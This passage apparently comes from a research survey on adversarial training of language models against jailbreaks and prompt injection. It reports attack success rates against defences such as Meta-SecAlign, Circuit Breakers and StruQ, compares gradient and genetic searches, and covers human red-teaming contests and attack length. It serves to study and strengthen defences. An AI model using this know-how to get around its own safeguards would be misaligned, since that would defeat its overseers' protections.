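Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Three of the defences involved training on attacks. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools. The rate against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, reached 100% on HarmBench requests, and attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tried.

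These results resemble the collapse of image defences in 2018, but they don't cover R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT. Nasr and colleagues distinguish training on attacks prepared in advance from training that optimises attacks against the current weights, and for images only the second kind gave lasting robustness. Chen and colleagues' results support the same distinction for text. When they attacked Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo with up to 800 tries per case, the success rate was 81.3% with no defence, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%).

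Gradients are a much weaker guide for attacks on text than on images. Against the Llama model trained with DPO on searched attacks, GCG succeeded only 8.7% of the time despite full access to the weights, while the genetic search, which sees only replies, succeeded 29.2% of the time. This gap would be a sign of gradient masking in an image classifier, but in a language model it may only mean that GCG searches poorly, so it is much weaker evidence of masking.

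People still find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in all of them. The low attack success rates for SecPO and DAT were measured with automated attacks, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

Even the same attack can give conflicting results in different papers. On the first 40 *HarmBench* requests, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's success rate depends on the attacker model and its settings, which may explain the reversal.

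### How strong the training attack needs to be

For text, fresh attacks seem to matter more than extra solver steps. When *MixAT* generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The 12.5% is one request lower than the 15.0% in the paper's main results.) Chen and colleagues reused the attacks from their Llama run to train Qwen3.6-27B. With DPO, the genetic search still succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed attacks. With the SecPO loss, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, so a better outer update can make up for much of the weakness of reused attacks.

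Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small model with one-step continuous attacks and found robustness comparable to ten-step training, with slightly worse general ability. Fine-tuning without attacks gave no robustness. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. However, the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, and the re-tests by Hu and colleagues show that resistance to GCG is weak evidence of resistance to generated prompts.

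Attack length is another measure of strength, which has no counterpart for images of fixed size. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that resisting a suffix of length M requires training only on suffixes of length proportional to √M. An attack four times as long would need training suffixes only twice as long. The proof covers a simplified linear model, but in tests on real language models, the attack success rate also rose with the ratio of √M to the training length.

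No one has yet run a comparison for language models like Gowal and colleagues', which varied the number of attack steps from one to sixteen and held everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues used 240 tries per example throughout and say that strong tests required too many resources for them to check their settings systematically. Their results can't show whether 24 tries would have been enough or whether 2,400 would have helped.
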